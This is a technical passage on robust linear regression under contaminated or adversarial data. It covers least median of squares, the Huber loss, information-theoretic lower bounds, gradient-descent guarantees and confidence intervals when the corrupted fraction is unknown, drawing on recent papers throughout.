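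Nobody has established what, if anything, went wrong on those days, so the table shows that the methods disagree but not which one is right. Rousseeuw recognized this difficulty with real data, so his 1984 paper takes a well-behaved set of 20 measurements on the density of wood, with six coefficients to estimate, and replaces four observations with moderate outliers. The least-squares residuals look unremarkable except for observation 11, which is not one of the outliers. The least-median-of-squares residuals make all four outliers easy to spot, and the two methods give −1.475 and −0.238 for the same coefficient. Rousseeuw advises running both methods and trusting least squares if they agree closely.

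Accurate samples can spoil a fit. R Documentation's *Hertzsprung-Russell Diagram Data of Star Cluster CYG OB1* gives the logarithms of surface temperature and light intensity for 47 stars. Of these, 43 lie in a steep band, the main sequence, and the other four are giants. The giants are contamination only if the goal is to fit a line to the main sequence. They make up 8.5 per cent of the data, and SAS's *Example 12.1 Robust Regression and Leverage Points* reports that they greatly affect the least-squares fit. Least median of squares gives a slope of 3.97, according to SAS's *Example 12.1 LMS and LTS with Substantial Leverage Points*.

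## What no method can recover

In the example with a feature of 0 or 2, least squares through the origin converged to a slope of 7, but adding an intercept to the fit gave the true slope of 2 from the same data. The data did determine the slope, so the error came from the method. With other contaminated data, no method can tell which coefficients are the true ones, because two different lists of coefficients produce exactly the same distribution of samples.

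Suppose the coefficients w₁ with one kind of corruption produce the same data distribution as w₂ with another kind. Then any method's estimate has the same distribution in both cases. Every estimate is at least ½‖w₁ − w₂‖ away from w₁ or w₂, so in at least one of the cases the error is at least that large with probability at least ½, at any sample size. To find what no method can recover, we look for such pairs that are as far apart as possible.

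### A feature that never varies

Norman and colleagues give an example in which the only feature equals 1 for every sample, there is no ordinary noise, and α = ½. The true coefficient w* is either 1 or −1, and the adversary adds b = −2w* to half the responses. The clean responses equal w* and the corrupted ones equal −w*, so the learner sees half 1s and half −1s whether w* is 1 or −1.

The best answer is 0, which has a prediction error of ½ in both cases. Any other answer has a larger error in one of them. If the values are 100 and −100 instead of 1 and −1, the unavoidable error is 5000.

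Norman and colleagues conclude that an adversary can make any learner fail arbitrarily badly when the features are not centred. To do this, the adversary must corrupt at least half the samples. With α = 0.4, 60 per cent of the responses would equal w*, and the learner could recover it by taking the most common value. If there were also noise of size at most σ, the median response would still be within σ of w*.

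A feature that always equals 1 is an intercept, so the example shows that nobody can recover an intercept when half the responses are shifted. Either of two conditions removes the difficulty:

- **Centred features.** A constant feature with mean zero is zero for every sample, so its coefficient has no effect on any prediction. The learner still cannot estimate the coefficient but no longer needs it. Norman and colleagues prove that with centred features the prediction error can go to zero for any α below 1, even if some features are redundant.
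- **A positive definite covariance matrix.** This means that the features vary in every direction, and the learner can then estimate w* itself, whether or not the features are centred. Take the feature that is 0 or 2. At 0 the responses have the distribution of ε + b, and at 2 they have the same distribution moved by 2w*. Comparing the two groups gives w*, whatever the adversary chose for b.

The second condition uses the covariance matrix, not the matrix E[xxᵀ] from the normal equations. If a feature always equals 1, E[x²] is 1, so least squares has a unique solution, but the variance is 0 and the solution may be meaningless.

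The variation must also be spread over enough samples. If a feature is non-zero in only five samples and α = 0.9, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five are corrupted. d'Orsi and colleagues therefore require that, for every weighted sum of the features, no group of about d/(1 − α)² samples accounts for more than 81 per cent of the sum of squares. They show that a weaker condition of this kind is necessary.

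### Two clean models, one mixture

Under whole-pair contamination, the adversary can hide the difference between two models even when the features vary and α is small. Chen, Gao and Ren, in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), give a condition for this. If the total-variation distance between two clean distributions P₁ and P₂ is at most

α/(1 − α),

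then the adversary can make their mixtures identical.

Suppose the distance between P₁ and P₂ is exactly α/(1 − α). The area under the curve that follows the higher of their two densities at each point is 1 plus this distance, which equals 1/(1 − α). Multiplying the curve by 1 − α therefore gives the density of a distribution R. This density is everywhere at least 1 − α times the density of P₁ and at least 1 − α times the density of P₂. By the membership test for Huber mixtures, R is both a mixture with clean part P₁ and a mixture with clean part P₂.

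When P₁ is the true distribution, the adversary produces R by adding samples where P₂ has the higher density, and when P₂ is the true distribution, by adding them where P₁ does. If the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is smaller than α/(1 − α), the adversary draws some of the "corrupted" samples from the clean distribution. If it is larger, no contamination can make the two mixtures equal. Equal mixtures require (1 − α)(P₁ − P₂) = α(Q₂ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the contaminating distributions, and the total variation distance between Q₁ and Q₂ is at most 1.

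Now take one standard normal feature, normal noise with standard deviation σ, and two slopes a distance Δ apart. Given x, the two models predict normal responses whose means differ by Δ|x|, and the distance between these two distributions is about Δ|x|/(√(2π)σ). The average of |x| is √(2/π), so the distance between the two models is about

Δ/(πσ).

With α = 0.1, the adversary can hide a distance of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, which gives Δ = πσ/9, or about 0.35σ. No method can tell two slopes this close apart, so an error of about 0.18σ is unavoidable. (The exact distance is (2/π)·arctan(Δ/2σ), which gives Δ = 0.353σ and an error of 0.176σ.)

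Suppose the two candidate slopes are 0.18σ and −0.18σ. Reversing the sign of x then leaves the mixture R unchanged. If the true slope is positive, the corrupted samples pair a positive feature with a negative response, or a negative feature with a positive response. Most of these responses are of ordinary size, so the samples don't stand out as outliers. Least squares returns a slope of zero on this mixture, and no method has a smaller worst-case error over the two candidates. Least squares differs from robust methods in that much larger corruptions can move its estimate even further from the true slope.

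More data does not reduce the unavoidable error. On clean data, the typical error for one feature is σ/√n, which falls to 0.18σ after about 32 samples. With α = 0.01, the unavoidable error is 0.016σ, about the same as the typical error from 4,000 clean samples. The unavoidable error is proportional to σ because ordinary noise makes nearby slopes look alike. Without that noise, more than half the samples lie exactly on the true line for any α below ½, and a learner with enough data can find that line.

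### The limit at one half

The exact formula for one normal feature puts the unavoidable error at σ·tan(πα/(2(1 − α))), which grows faster and faster as α approaches ½.

| α | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016σ |
| 0.1 | 0.18σ |
| 0.2 | 0.41σ |
| 0.3 | 0.80σ |
| 0.4 | 1.7σ |
| 0.49 | 16σ |

At α = ½, no method can guarantee a bounded error. The ratio α/(1 − α) equals 1, the largest possible total-variation distance, so the adversary can make any two models indistinguishable. If the true model is P₁, the adversary draws the corrupted samples from P₂, and vice versa. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* that, by symmetry, nobody can know which half of the data is genuine. They add that even the easier task of returning both candidate models is computationally hard in general.

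The limit of ½ also holds in version (b), where the features are clean, because the adversary can place each corrupted response on a second line. It does not hold in versions (c) and (d) if the features vary. In version (c), the corrupted responses are shifted up or down but still follow the true slope. In version (d), they do not depend on the feature, so only the clean responses can follow a sloping line. Norman and colleagues use a constant feature, which removes these differences between the versions, so the limit of ½ applies to their example.

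### The smallest possible errors

For whole-pair contamination, Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, proved that the smallest possible worst-case error is of order

σ(√(d/n) + α)

when the features are Gaussian and α is below some constant. The first term is the clean error, and the second comes from models that the adversary can make identical. Gao also gave an estimator that reaches this rate. It scores each candidate w by its regression depth. For a given direction, this means counting the samples whose residual has the same sign as their feature in that direction, and the depth is the lowest such share over all directions. The estimator picks the candidate with the greatest depth, which is impractical to compute with many features.

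The term σα does not depend on d, so contamination changes the order of the error only when α exceeds √(d/n), that is, when more than about √(nd) of the n samples are corrupted. With 1,000 samples, this threshold is about 100 for ten features and 200 for forty. More features raise the threshold only because they increase the error on clean data.

A method can have a high breakdown point and still miss this rate. Gao cites an example from Chen, Gao and Ren, who also showed that good performance under Huber contamination implies a high breakdown point.

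Under feature-independent corruption, the smallest possible error is of order

σ√(d/n)/(1 − α),

which goes to zero as n grows even if most samples are corrupted. With ten features, a million samples and α = 0.9, it is about 0.03σ. A learner who could see the hidden coin tosses would keep the 100,000 clean samples and have an error of 0.01σ, so not knowing which samples are clean makes the error about three times larger.

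The factor 1/(1 − α) follows from the same membership test. The normal density with standard deviation σ/(1 − α) is everywhere at least 1 − α times the normal density with standard deviation σ. If corruption replaces the ordinary noise, the adversary can therefore choose it so that the total noise is exactly normal with standard deviation σ/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, the learner sees data with normal noise of standard deviation 10σ. Least squares is the best method on such data, and no method can beat the clean rate for that noise level.

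This argument depends on ordinary noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that without it, about d/(1 − α) samples are enough to recover w* exactly given unlimited computing time, whereas the noisy problem requires about d/(1 − α)². For ten features and α = 0.99, that is 1,000 samples without noise and 100,000 with it.

Version (b) lies between these two cases. In April 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that with clean Gaussian features and corruption that depends on them, the smallest possible error is of order

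σ(√(d/n) + α/√log(nα²/d + e)),

where e is 2.718..., the base of the natural logarithm. The table gives the value of each formula for d = 10, α = 0.1 and σ = 1. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the trends matter.

| Version | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Whole-pair contamination | 0.20 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| (b) Clean features, dependent response | 0.19 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
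| (c) Feature-independent corruption | 0.11 | 0.0035 | 0.00011 |

In version (b) the error goes to zero for a fixed small α, but extremely slowly. Reducing the corruption term to a tenth of σα requires nα²/d to be about e¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³. Consistency is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, although large data sets can reduce the corruption term by a factor of two or three.

### Why large features carry extra information

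In version (b), the coin has the same bias at every value of the feature, so the adversary has to hide the difference between two slopes separately at each x. With α = 0.1, it can hide a gap of at most 0.28σ between two predicted responses. Two slopes that are Δ apart predict responses that are Δ|x| apart, so the adversary fails at any x where Δ|x| exceeds 0.28σ.

| Distance between the slopes | Largest feature at which the adversary can hide it | Samples with a larger feature |
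|---|---|---|
| 0.35σ | 0.79 | 43 per cent |
| 0.2σ | 1.40 | 16 per cent |
| 0.1σ | 2.79 | 1 in 190 |
| 0.05σ | 5.59 | 1 in 44 million |

Only the samples in the last column help the learner distinguish the slopes. They quickly become rare, which explains the slow logarithm in the formula.

For a single feature, Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into a simple method. The learner drops every sample whose feature is smaller than some threshold t and runs median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, on the rest. With n(t) samples left, the error is of order

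(σ/t)(1/√n(t) + α).

A higher threshold reduces the effect of the corruption but leaves fewer samples, and the best threshold grows slowly with n. This method keeps only the most extreme points, which robust methods usually discard. That is safe because the adversary cannot change the features.

With many features, overall length does little to distinguish samples. If there are 10,000 independent standard normal features, nearly every sample has a length between 98 and 102. But some samples are still extreme in any given direction, so Diakonikolas and colleagues modify Gao's depth to use only those samples for each direction. Searching over all directions is infeasible for large d, and they give formal evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on an error of order σα.

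The proof that no method can beat the new rate compares at least 2ᵈ candidate coefficient vectors, because two are not enough to give the right rate. The adversary can make many candidates indistinguishable almost as easily as two. For normal responses with the same standard deviation σ, the area under the upper outline of the density curves exceeds 1 by at most r/(√(2π)σ), where r is the gap between the lowest and highest means, no matter how many candidates lie in between.

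The distribution of the features therefore matters. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the √log in the formula becomes log. In the example above, with a million samples, this lowers the corruption term from 0.038 to 0.014. The tails do not affect the rate on clean data or under whole-pair contamination.

Bounded features do not help in this way. The spring's loads never exceed 4 kg, so the predictions of two slopes that differ by Δ are never more than 4Δ apart. With α = 0.1 and reading errors of 0.3 cm, the adversary can hide any Δ up to 0.28 × 0.3/4 = 0.021 cm per kilogram. The learner therefore cannot avoid an error of about 0.01 cm per kilogram, however many readings there are.

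### The error in an earlier lower bound

*ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems* (Chinot, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) contains the faulty proof mentioned earlier, which seemed to rule out the faster rate in version (b). The proof used the upper-outline construction for whole pairs. In the example with slopes 0.35σ apart, the two models agree at x = 0 and differ more as the feature grows, so the construction puts no corrupted samples at x = 0 and too many at large values. The mean square of the feature is about 2 among corrupted samples and 1 among clean ones, or about 1.1 overall, but version (b) requires it to be exactly 1.

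Chinot's broader conclusion still holds for linear regression, because the paper is about an adversary who can choose which responses to corrupt, and the bound σ(√(d/n) + α) holds for that adversary. The proof leaves the features clean and lets the probability of corruption vary with x, so that the adversary uses up the budget on the samples that would otherwise reveal the slope. For the same two slopes, that probability is zero at x = 0, 12 per cent at x = 1 and 29 per cent at x = 3, and its average is just under 10 per cent.

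### Bounds without assumptions on the features

The rates so far assume Gaussian or nearly Gaussian features. Chen and colleagues allow any features of length at most 1 and coefficients of length at most R, so no clean prediction exceeds R. Each response is corrupted with probability α, and the adversary can choose its new value using everything else in the problem. For any α below ½, every method then has a mean squared prediction error of at least order α²σ². Their proof reduces the problem to estimating a mean, which is regression on a constant feature. This is consistent with the faster rate for version (b), which relies on large feature values that a constant feature lacks.

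Their own algorithm nearly matches this bound. With enough data, its root-mean-square prediction error is of order σα√log(1/α), which does not depend on R. But the problem becomes much harder if the adversary has either of two further powers:

- **Choosing which responses to corrupt.** Suppose the feature is 1 for a share α of the samples and 0 for the rest, and w* is R or −R. Only the samples with a feature of 1 say anything about w*, and the adversary corrupts exactly those.
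- **Changing the features of randomly chosen samples.** The adversary turns samples with a feature of 0 into samples with a feature of 1 and gives them the response −w*. If there are as many of these as there are genuine samples with a feature of 1, the learner cannot tell R from −R.

In both cases, any method has a mean squared prediction error of at least order αR². This is far larger than α²σ² if predictions vary much more than the noise. For example, with α = 0.01, R = 100 and σ = 1, αR² is 100 and α²σ² is 0.0001.

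The same idea shows why the whole-pair rate σ(√(d/n) + α) needs an assumption about the features. Let the clean feature be 3 or −3 with probability 1/18 each and 0 otherwise, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. With α = 0.1, clean samples with a non-zero feature make up 0.9 × 1/9 = 10 per cent of the data. The adversary puts the corrupted samples, another 10 per cent, at 3 and −3, with responses that follow slope −w*. Half the informative samples now follow slope w* and half follow −w*, so the unavoidable error is at least |w*|, which can be arbitrarily large. For a smaller α, a rarer and larger feature has the same effect. Adil and colleagues note that efficient robust regression needs a stronger assumption on the features than bounded covariance, and that this requirement is information-theoretic, so more computation cannot remove it.

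In version (b), the adversary could corrupt only a tenth of the samples at 3 and −3, and the other nine tenths would still show the true slope.

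## Replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss

If the corruption is independent of the features and the features vary in every direction, the data contain enough information to recover w* for any α below 1. Least squares with an intercept also recovers w*, but the number of samples it needs grows with the size of the corruption. A learner can avoid this increase by limiting each sample's influence on the coefficients.

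### The clipped gradient

For a residual s, the Huber loss with threshold R is

h_R(s) = ½s² if |s| ≤ R, and R(|s| − ½R) otherwise.

At |s| = R both formulas give ½R² and both curves have the same steepness, so the two pieces join smoothly. The derivative is

φ_R(s) = min{R, max{s, −R}},

which is the residual itself, clipped to the range from −R to R. A sample therefore pulls on the coefficients with its features times this clipped residual, not the full residual as in least squares.

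To compare the losses on the four spring readings, suppose that R is 1 cm and someone adds b centimetres to the 4 kg reading. The table gives that sample's pull at the true slope of 2 and the slope fitted with each loss.

| b (cm) | Pull, squared loss | Pull, Huber loss | Slope, squared loss | Slope, Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 4 | 2.69 | 2.27 |
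| 73.8 | 296 | 4 | 11.86 | 2.27 |
| 7500 | 30,001 | 4 | 1002 | 2.27 |

Once b exceeds about 1.9 cm, the Huber slope stays at 2.27, however large the error is. (Clipping limits the residual but not the load that multiplies it, so a corrupted load could still pull without limit.)

In the example where the feature is 0 or 2, one response in a hundred is 1000 too high, and the fit has no intercept, the least squares slope is off by 5. The Huber loss with R = 10 lowers the error to 0.05, but more data does not reduce it further, because all the corrupted samples at x = 2 pull the slope upwards. Subtracting the mean from the feature makes it −1 or 1. The corrupted samples at 1 then pull the slope up as much as those at −1 pull it down, so the error is zero.

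### Why the minimum stays at w*

Norman and colleagues turn this cancellation into a general proof. They assume that w* has length at most D and search only among candidates within the same limit. They also assume that every feature vector has length at most 1 and that the noise never exceeds σ in absolute value, so σ here is a bound, not a standard deviation.

Let L_R(w) be the average Huber loss over the contaminated data, F(w) the average squared loss on clean data (with the factor ½), and H(w) the average Huber loss over the corrupted samples alone. The argument begins by showing that

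L_R(w) = (1 − α)F(w) + αH(w).

For a clean sample, the residual is at most 2D + σ in absolute value, because |⟨w, x⟩| and |⟨w*, x⟩| are both at most D. If R ≥ 2D + σ, every clean sample stays on the quadratic part of the loss. The proof then uses independence for the first time. Since b is independent of x and ε, the samples with b = 0 have the clean distribution, and their average loss is F(w).

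Next comes the claim that H is smallest at w*. Under a candidate w, a corrupted sample has the residual

ε + b − ⟨w − w*, x⟩.

With ε and b fixed, ⟨w − w*, x⟩ averages to zero over x, because x is centred and independent of ε and b. The average residual is therefore ε + b, which is the residual under w*. Since the Huber loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over x is at least the loss at this average residual. Averaging over ε and b then gives H(w) ≥ H(w*).

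Subtracting L_R(w*) from L_R(w) and dropping the non-negative term α(H(w) − H(w*)) gives

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ (L_R(w) − L_R(w*)) / (1 − α).

A learner who gets close to the minimum of the contaminated Huber loss therefore gets close to the best possible prediction error on clean data. With α = 0.7, getting within 0.003 of the minimum Huber loss guarantees a prediction error on clean data within 0.01 of the best possible.

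If b has finite variance, the same argument works for the squared loss, because every step still holds as R goes to infinity. This agrees with the earlier finding that least squares is consistent when the features are centred. Centring therefore puts the minimum in the right place, and clipping makes it possible to find that minimum from a number of samples that does not depend on the size of b.

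### Gradient descent on the Huber loss

Norman and colleagues look for the minimum with stochastic gradient descent, the sample-by-sample method of their simulation. For centred features and n samples, the method is:

1. Start from w = 0, with a step size of D/(R√n).
2. For each sample, compute ⟨w, x⟩ − y, clip it to between −R and R, and multiply by x. Subtract the step size times the result from w.
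3. If w is now longer than D, shorten it to length D.
4. After the last sample, return the average of all the values of w along the way.

No sample can move w by more than D/√n, even if the adversary added a billion to its response. With 10,000 samples, that limit is a hundredth of D.

Because the clipped pulls never exceed R, a standard theorem on convex functions bounds the excess Huber loss by RD/√n on average. The inequality above then gives an expected excess prediction error of at most

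RD / ((1 − α)√n).

The corruption b does not appear in the bound. The learner does not have to know α, and the features may be redundant, as when someone records the same load twice.

The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/(1 − α)². With D = 1, σ = 0.1 and R = 6.1, guaranteeing an excess error of 0.01 takes about 380,000 samples at α = 0.01 and about 4.1 million at α = 0.7, which is eleven times as many. A learner who could see which samples were clean would need only 3.3 times as many at α = 0.7 as at α = 0.01.

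If the features vary in every direction, the guarantee improves. Suppose that their variance is at least ρ in each direction. The clean part of L_R then curves upwards at a rate of at least (1 − α)ρ. The corrupted part is convex, so it cannot reduce the curvature. With such a curved loss, the learner can use steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the samples so far, and average only the second half of the values of w. Norman and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from w* is then at most

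72R² / ((1 − α)²ρ²n).

This version does not require centred features, because the learner centres them. Subtracting the mean E[x] from each feature vector leaves the constant ⟨w*, E[x]⟩ in every response. By the same Jensen argument, this constant does not move the minimum.

If the learner doesn't know the mean, it estimates the mean from n samples and uses n fresh samples for the gradient steps. The fresh samples are independent of the estimated mean, which keeps the proof simple. A small error in the mean shifts the minimum slightly, which adds a factor of 2 log n + 1 to the bound, or about 29 for a million samples.

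These bounds have the right dependence on n and α, and also on d when the features vary equally in all directions. But they are proportional to R, whereas the error of the best possible methods is proportional to σ.

### Choosing the threshold

Norman and colleagues set R = 6D + σ. The value 2D + σ would be enough for centred features, but the larger one allows for feature vectors that may double in length after the learner subtracts the mean. Both values depend on D, the learner's guess at the largest possible length of w*. This dependence is a weakness. A cautious learner who sets D = 100 instead of D = 1 raises the bound on the squared distance about 9,700-fold, whereas the error of least squares on clean data does not depend on w*.

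The proof needs the large threshold, but if the features are centred, w* minimizes L_R for every R above zero, as Jensen's inequality applied to all the samples at once shows. With a smaller R, some clean samples reach the linear part of the loss and the split into F and H fails, so one needs a different argument for how sharply L_R rises away from w*.

How much does a large R cost in practice? Take centred features, normal noise with standard deviation 1, and corruption so large that every corrupted sample ends up clipped. For large n, minimizing the Huber loss then takes about

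[(1 − α)E[φ_R(ε)²] + αR²] / [(1 − α)P(|ε| ≤ R)]²

times as many samples as least squares on clean data. The numerator is the mean square of the clipped residuals at w*, and each corrupted sample adds R² to it. The denominator contains the share of samples on the quadratic part of the loss. Only these change their pull as w moves, so only they help to locate the minimum.

| R, in standard deviations of the noise | Sample multiple at α = 0.01 | Sample multiple at α = 0.7 |
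|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 38 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 780 |
| 100 | 103 | 78,000 |

The best thresholds are about the size of the noise, or smaller when corruption is heavy. A threshold that is too small does little harm, but one that is far too large loses most of the benefit of clipping. With D = 1 and noise uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, as in the 2022 simulation, 6D + σ is about 106 standard deviations, so the last row roughly applies.

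Bounded noise is also unrealistic. For normal noise, no finite R keeps every clean sample on the quadratic part. Norman and colleagues extend their result to sub-Gaussian noise and features, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, by letting R grow in proportion to √log n.

To choose R near the noise level, the learner has to know roughly what that level is. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss*, avoid the choice by using the absolute value of the residual as the loss, which corresponds to an extremely small R. Each sample then pulls with its features times +1 or −1, according to the sign of its residual. At zero the absolute value has a corner, which usually slows gradient descent down. But averaging over normal features and normal noise rounds the corner off, and the gradient of the expected loss becomes

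c(w) · E[xxᵀ](w − w*),

where c(w) is a positive number. On clean data, the squared loss has the same gradient without c(w). The corruption can shrink the average pull towards w* but cannot turn it in another direction.

The shrinkage depends on how large the corruption is relative to the noise. Pesme and Flammarion replace α by an effective proportion,

α̃ = α(1 − E[exp(−b²/2σ²)]),

with the average taken over the corrupted samples and σ again the standard deviation. If the adversary adds one standard deviation to 70 per cent of the responses, α̃ is 0.28, and the factor 1/(1 − α̃)² in their error bound is 1.9 instead of 11. If the adversary adds five standard deviations, α̃ is practically equal to α. The leading term of their bound is σ²d/((1 − α̃)²n), but other terms that shrink at about the same speed grow with the distance between the starting point and w*. Their method thus also pays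 for a bad initial guess.

*A Piecewise Lyapunov Analysis of Sub-quadratic SGD*, a later study of this kind of algorithm, covers a whole family of losses.

The family of losses in that 2025 analysis includes the Huber loss and two related smooth losses. The main condition on the corruption is that some samples remain clean.

### Four earlier guarantees

The 2022 paper builds on earlier results for feature-independent corruption. *Convergence of the huber regression m-estimate in the presence of dense outliers* (Tsakonas, Jalden et al., 2014) showed that, for independent standard normal features, the minimizer of the Huber loss converges to w* at the usual 1/√n rate, even when the corrupted fraction is arbitrarily close to one. This analysis requires about d² samples, according to *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia et al., 2019).

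Suggala and colleagues keep the squared loss and remove samples instead. Their method fits least squares to the samples not marked as outliers, marks those with large residuals as outliers, and repeats. Earlier methods of this type used a fixed cut-off and could get stuck on a wrong set of outliers, and the best guarantee for them covered at most 1 per cent corruption. The new method adapts the cut-off and adds randomness in each round, which lets it move away from a wrong set. It needs only slightly more than d samples, and in simulations it ran up to 100 times faster than Huber regression.

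The theorem covers any α up to 1 − C/log log n, where C is a constant. This limit approaches 1 slowly as n grows, since log log n is only 2.6 for a million samples. Suggala and colleagues also apply the method to Cauchy noise by counting its extreme draws as corruption, and they get nearly the same error rate as with normal noise.

d'Orsi and colleagues went back to the Huber loss and reduced the sample size to the order of d/(1 − α)². With 100 features and α = 0.7, that is about 1,100 samples, where d² is 10,000 (constants left out in both cases).

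| Work | Features | Noise and corruption | Method | Sample size or squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsakonas and colleagues | Standard normal | Any corruption independent of the features | Minimize the Huber loss | About d² samples |
| Suggala and colleagues | Normal, centred | Sub-Gaussian noise, any independent corruption | Least squares with adaptive removal | About d log² d samples |
| Pesme and Flammarion | Normal, centred | Normal noise, any independent corruption | One pass on the absolute loss | σ²d/((1 − α̃)²n), plus terms for the starting point |
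| d'Orsi and colleagues, first theorem | Standard normal | Any values fixed in advance | Minimize the Huber loss | About d/(1 − α)² samples |
| d'Orsi and colleagues, second theorem | Fixed and well spread, centred or not | Symmetric around zero | Minimize the Huber loss | About d/(1 − α)² samples |
| Norman and colleagues | Bounded, variance at least ρ in every direction | Bounded noise, any independent corruption | One pass on the Huber loss | R²/((1 − α)²ρ²n) |

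Only the second theorem in d'Orsi's paper has the symmetry condition, but Norman and colleagues present the condition as a general limitation of the work and write that it "highly weakens the adversary". The paper, which first appeared as *Regress Consistently when Oblivious Outliers Overwhelm* (2020), also contains a theorem that replaces symmetry with the weaker condition that the noise has median zero.

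The two papers need different conditions for a simple reason. At w*, the average pull of all the samples is

E[φ_R(ε + b) x] = E[φ_R(ε + b)] · E[x],

because ε + b is independent of x. The product is zero if either factor is zero. Centred features make the second factor zero, and noise that is symmetric around zero makes the first factor zero. Norman and colleagues rely on the features and d'Orsi's second theorem relies on the noise, which is why that theorem allows features that are not centred.

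With mean-zero normal features, a learner can make the noise symmetric by tossing a fair coin for each sample and, on heads, reversing the signs of both x and y. The linear model still holds with the same w*, and the features remain independent of the new noise because reversing their signs doesn't change their distribution. The method fails if the feature always equals 1, because its sign after the coin toss shows whether the noise was reversed. This failure is unavoidable, since no method can recover an intercept when half the responses are shifted.

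Subtracting one sample from another works for any feature distribution. The difference of two independent samples follows the linear model with centred, symmetric features and symmetric noise. However, a pair is clean only if both samples are clean. With α = 0.7, only 9 per cent of pairs are certain to be clean, compared with 30 per cent of single samples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues constructed a consistent estimator for corruption that depends on the features, when the features themselves are normally distributed and uncorrupted. Their result refutes Pesme and Flammarion's earlier reason for focusing on feature-independent corruption, which was that no other contamination model permits consistency.

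### Estimating without knowing α

The general algorithm of Norman and colleagues does not use α, but the faster one needs it to set the step size, 1/((1 − α)ρt). They suggest instead using a method by Cutkosky and Orabona that adapts to the curvature automatically. The learner can also use an upper limit on α. Assuming α = 0.7 when the true value is 0.01 keeps the guarantee valid but makes the bound 3.3 times as large. If the assumed α is too small, the steps are too short and the theorem no longer applies.

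Minimizing the Huber loss over the whole data set does not involve α, so a learner can get a good estimate without knowing how much of the data is bad. However, the error in a single coefficient is of order σ/((1 − α)√n), so a confidence interval based on this formula requires α, which the data do not determine.

When estimating a simple centre with no features, not knowing α makes the shortest reliable interval much longer. Xie and colleagues cite a result by Luo and Gao for normal observations with standard deviation 1, except for a share α drawn from an arbitrary distribution. If α is known, the shortest reliable interval has length of order 1/√n + α. If it is unknown, the length is of order 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/α). With a million observations and α = 0.01, the two formulas give 0.011 and 0.73. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that the interval is longer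 when α is unknown because it has to remain valid under contamination even when the data contain no outliers.

The same problem arises when the corruption only shifts observations and leaves their ordinary noise intact. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies this setting, which is feature-independent corruption with a constant feature. Not knowing α does not slow estimation of the centre, but it makes confidence intervals longer. If the noise level σ is also unknown, no interval that works for every α can be shorter than order σn^(−1/8), and halving this bound takes 256 times as much data.

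Xie and colleagues proved in November 2025 that, when the features vary, one can construct an interval for a regression coefficient without knowing α, and its length is of the same order as if α were known.

The idea is clearest with one standard normal feature and the absolute loss. At the true slope, each residual equals the noise term z = ε + b, and the average pull is

(1/n) Σᵢ sign(zᵢ) xᵢ.

The adversary chooses the distribution of b, but multiplying an independent normal feature by +1 or −1 leaves it normal, so the average pull has standard deviation 1/√n whatever the adversary does. The interval consists of all candidate slopes at which the average pull is within 1.96/√n of zero. It contains the true slope with probability 95 per cent for every α.

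The recipe does not use α, but the interval gets longer as α grows. Moving the candidate slope away from the truth changes the pull of the clean samples but not the pull of samples with huge corruption. With more corrupted samples, the slope therefore has to move further before the average pull leaves the permitted range. With 10,000 samples, noise of standard deviation 1 and very large corruption, the interval is about 0.05 wide at α = 0.01 and about 0.16 wide at α = 0.7. The recipe does not work for a constant feature, because the signs of z are no longer multiplied by random features and the adversary can make most of them positive.

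With several features, the method first has to remove the influence of the others:

1. Regress the feature of interest on the other features by least squares, and keep the residuals. Least squares is safe here because the features are clean.
2. Regress the response on the same other features with the Huber loss, adjusting for the residuals from step 1, and subtract the part that the other features explain.
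3. Apply the interval to the two sets of residuals, with the smooth function tanh in place of the sign.

Step 2 leaves a small error, but the smoothness of tanh limits its effect. The features must have a symmetric distribution, which the learner can ensure by taking differences between samples.

The threshold affects the required sample size here too. If the learner rescales tanh and the Huber loss by a factor τ, the guarantee holds for any τ up to the order of the noise level, but the required sample size is proportional to 1/τ⁴, so halving τ multiplies it by 16.

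At a fixed threshold, the guarantee requires n to be at least a constant times d²/(1 − α)⁴. Ignoring the constant, that is about 100 samples for ten features at α = 0.01 and about 12,000 at α = 0.7. Estimating all the coefficients takes only about d/(1 − α)² samples, or 110 at α = 0.7. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a confidence interval requires a sample size proportional to d², even with unlimited computing time.

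## When the features are corrupted too

Clipping limits a sample's residual but not the features that multiply it. Under whole-pair contamination, the adversary also chooses the features, so it can make a sample's influence on the coefficients as large as it likes.

Suppose a clerk copies a row from another experiment, 40 kg and 3 cm, into the four spring readings. In median regression, this row has a downward pull of 40 on the slope whenever the slope is above 3/40. The four genuine readings have an upward pull of at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the fitted slope is exactly 3/40, or 0.075. The Huber loss with a threshold of 1 cm gives 0.081, and least squares gives 0.111. The true slope is 2, so all three fits are useless, and the two robust fits are slightly worse than least squares.

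### Leverage against median regression

For a line through the origin, each sample has its own slope, y/x. Least squares takes the mean of these slopes, weighted by x². Median regression takes their median, weighted by |x|. This weighted median is the slope with half the total weight on either side, so an extremely wrong response does no more harm than a moderately wrong one, but a sample's weight still grows with |x|.

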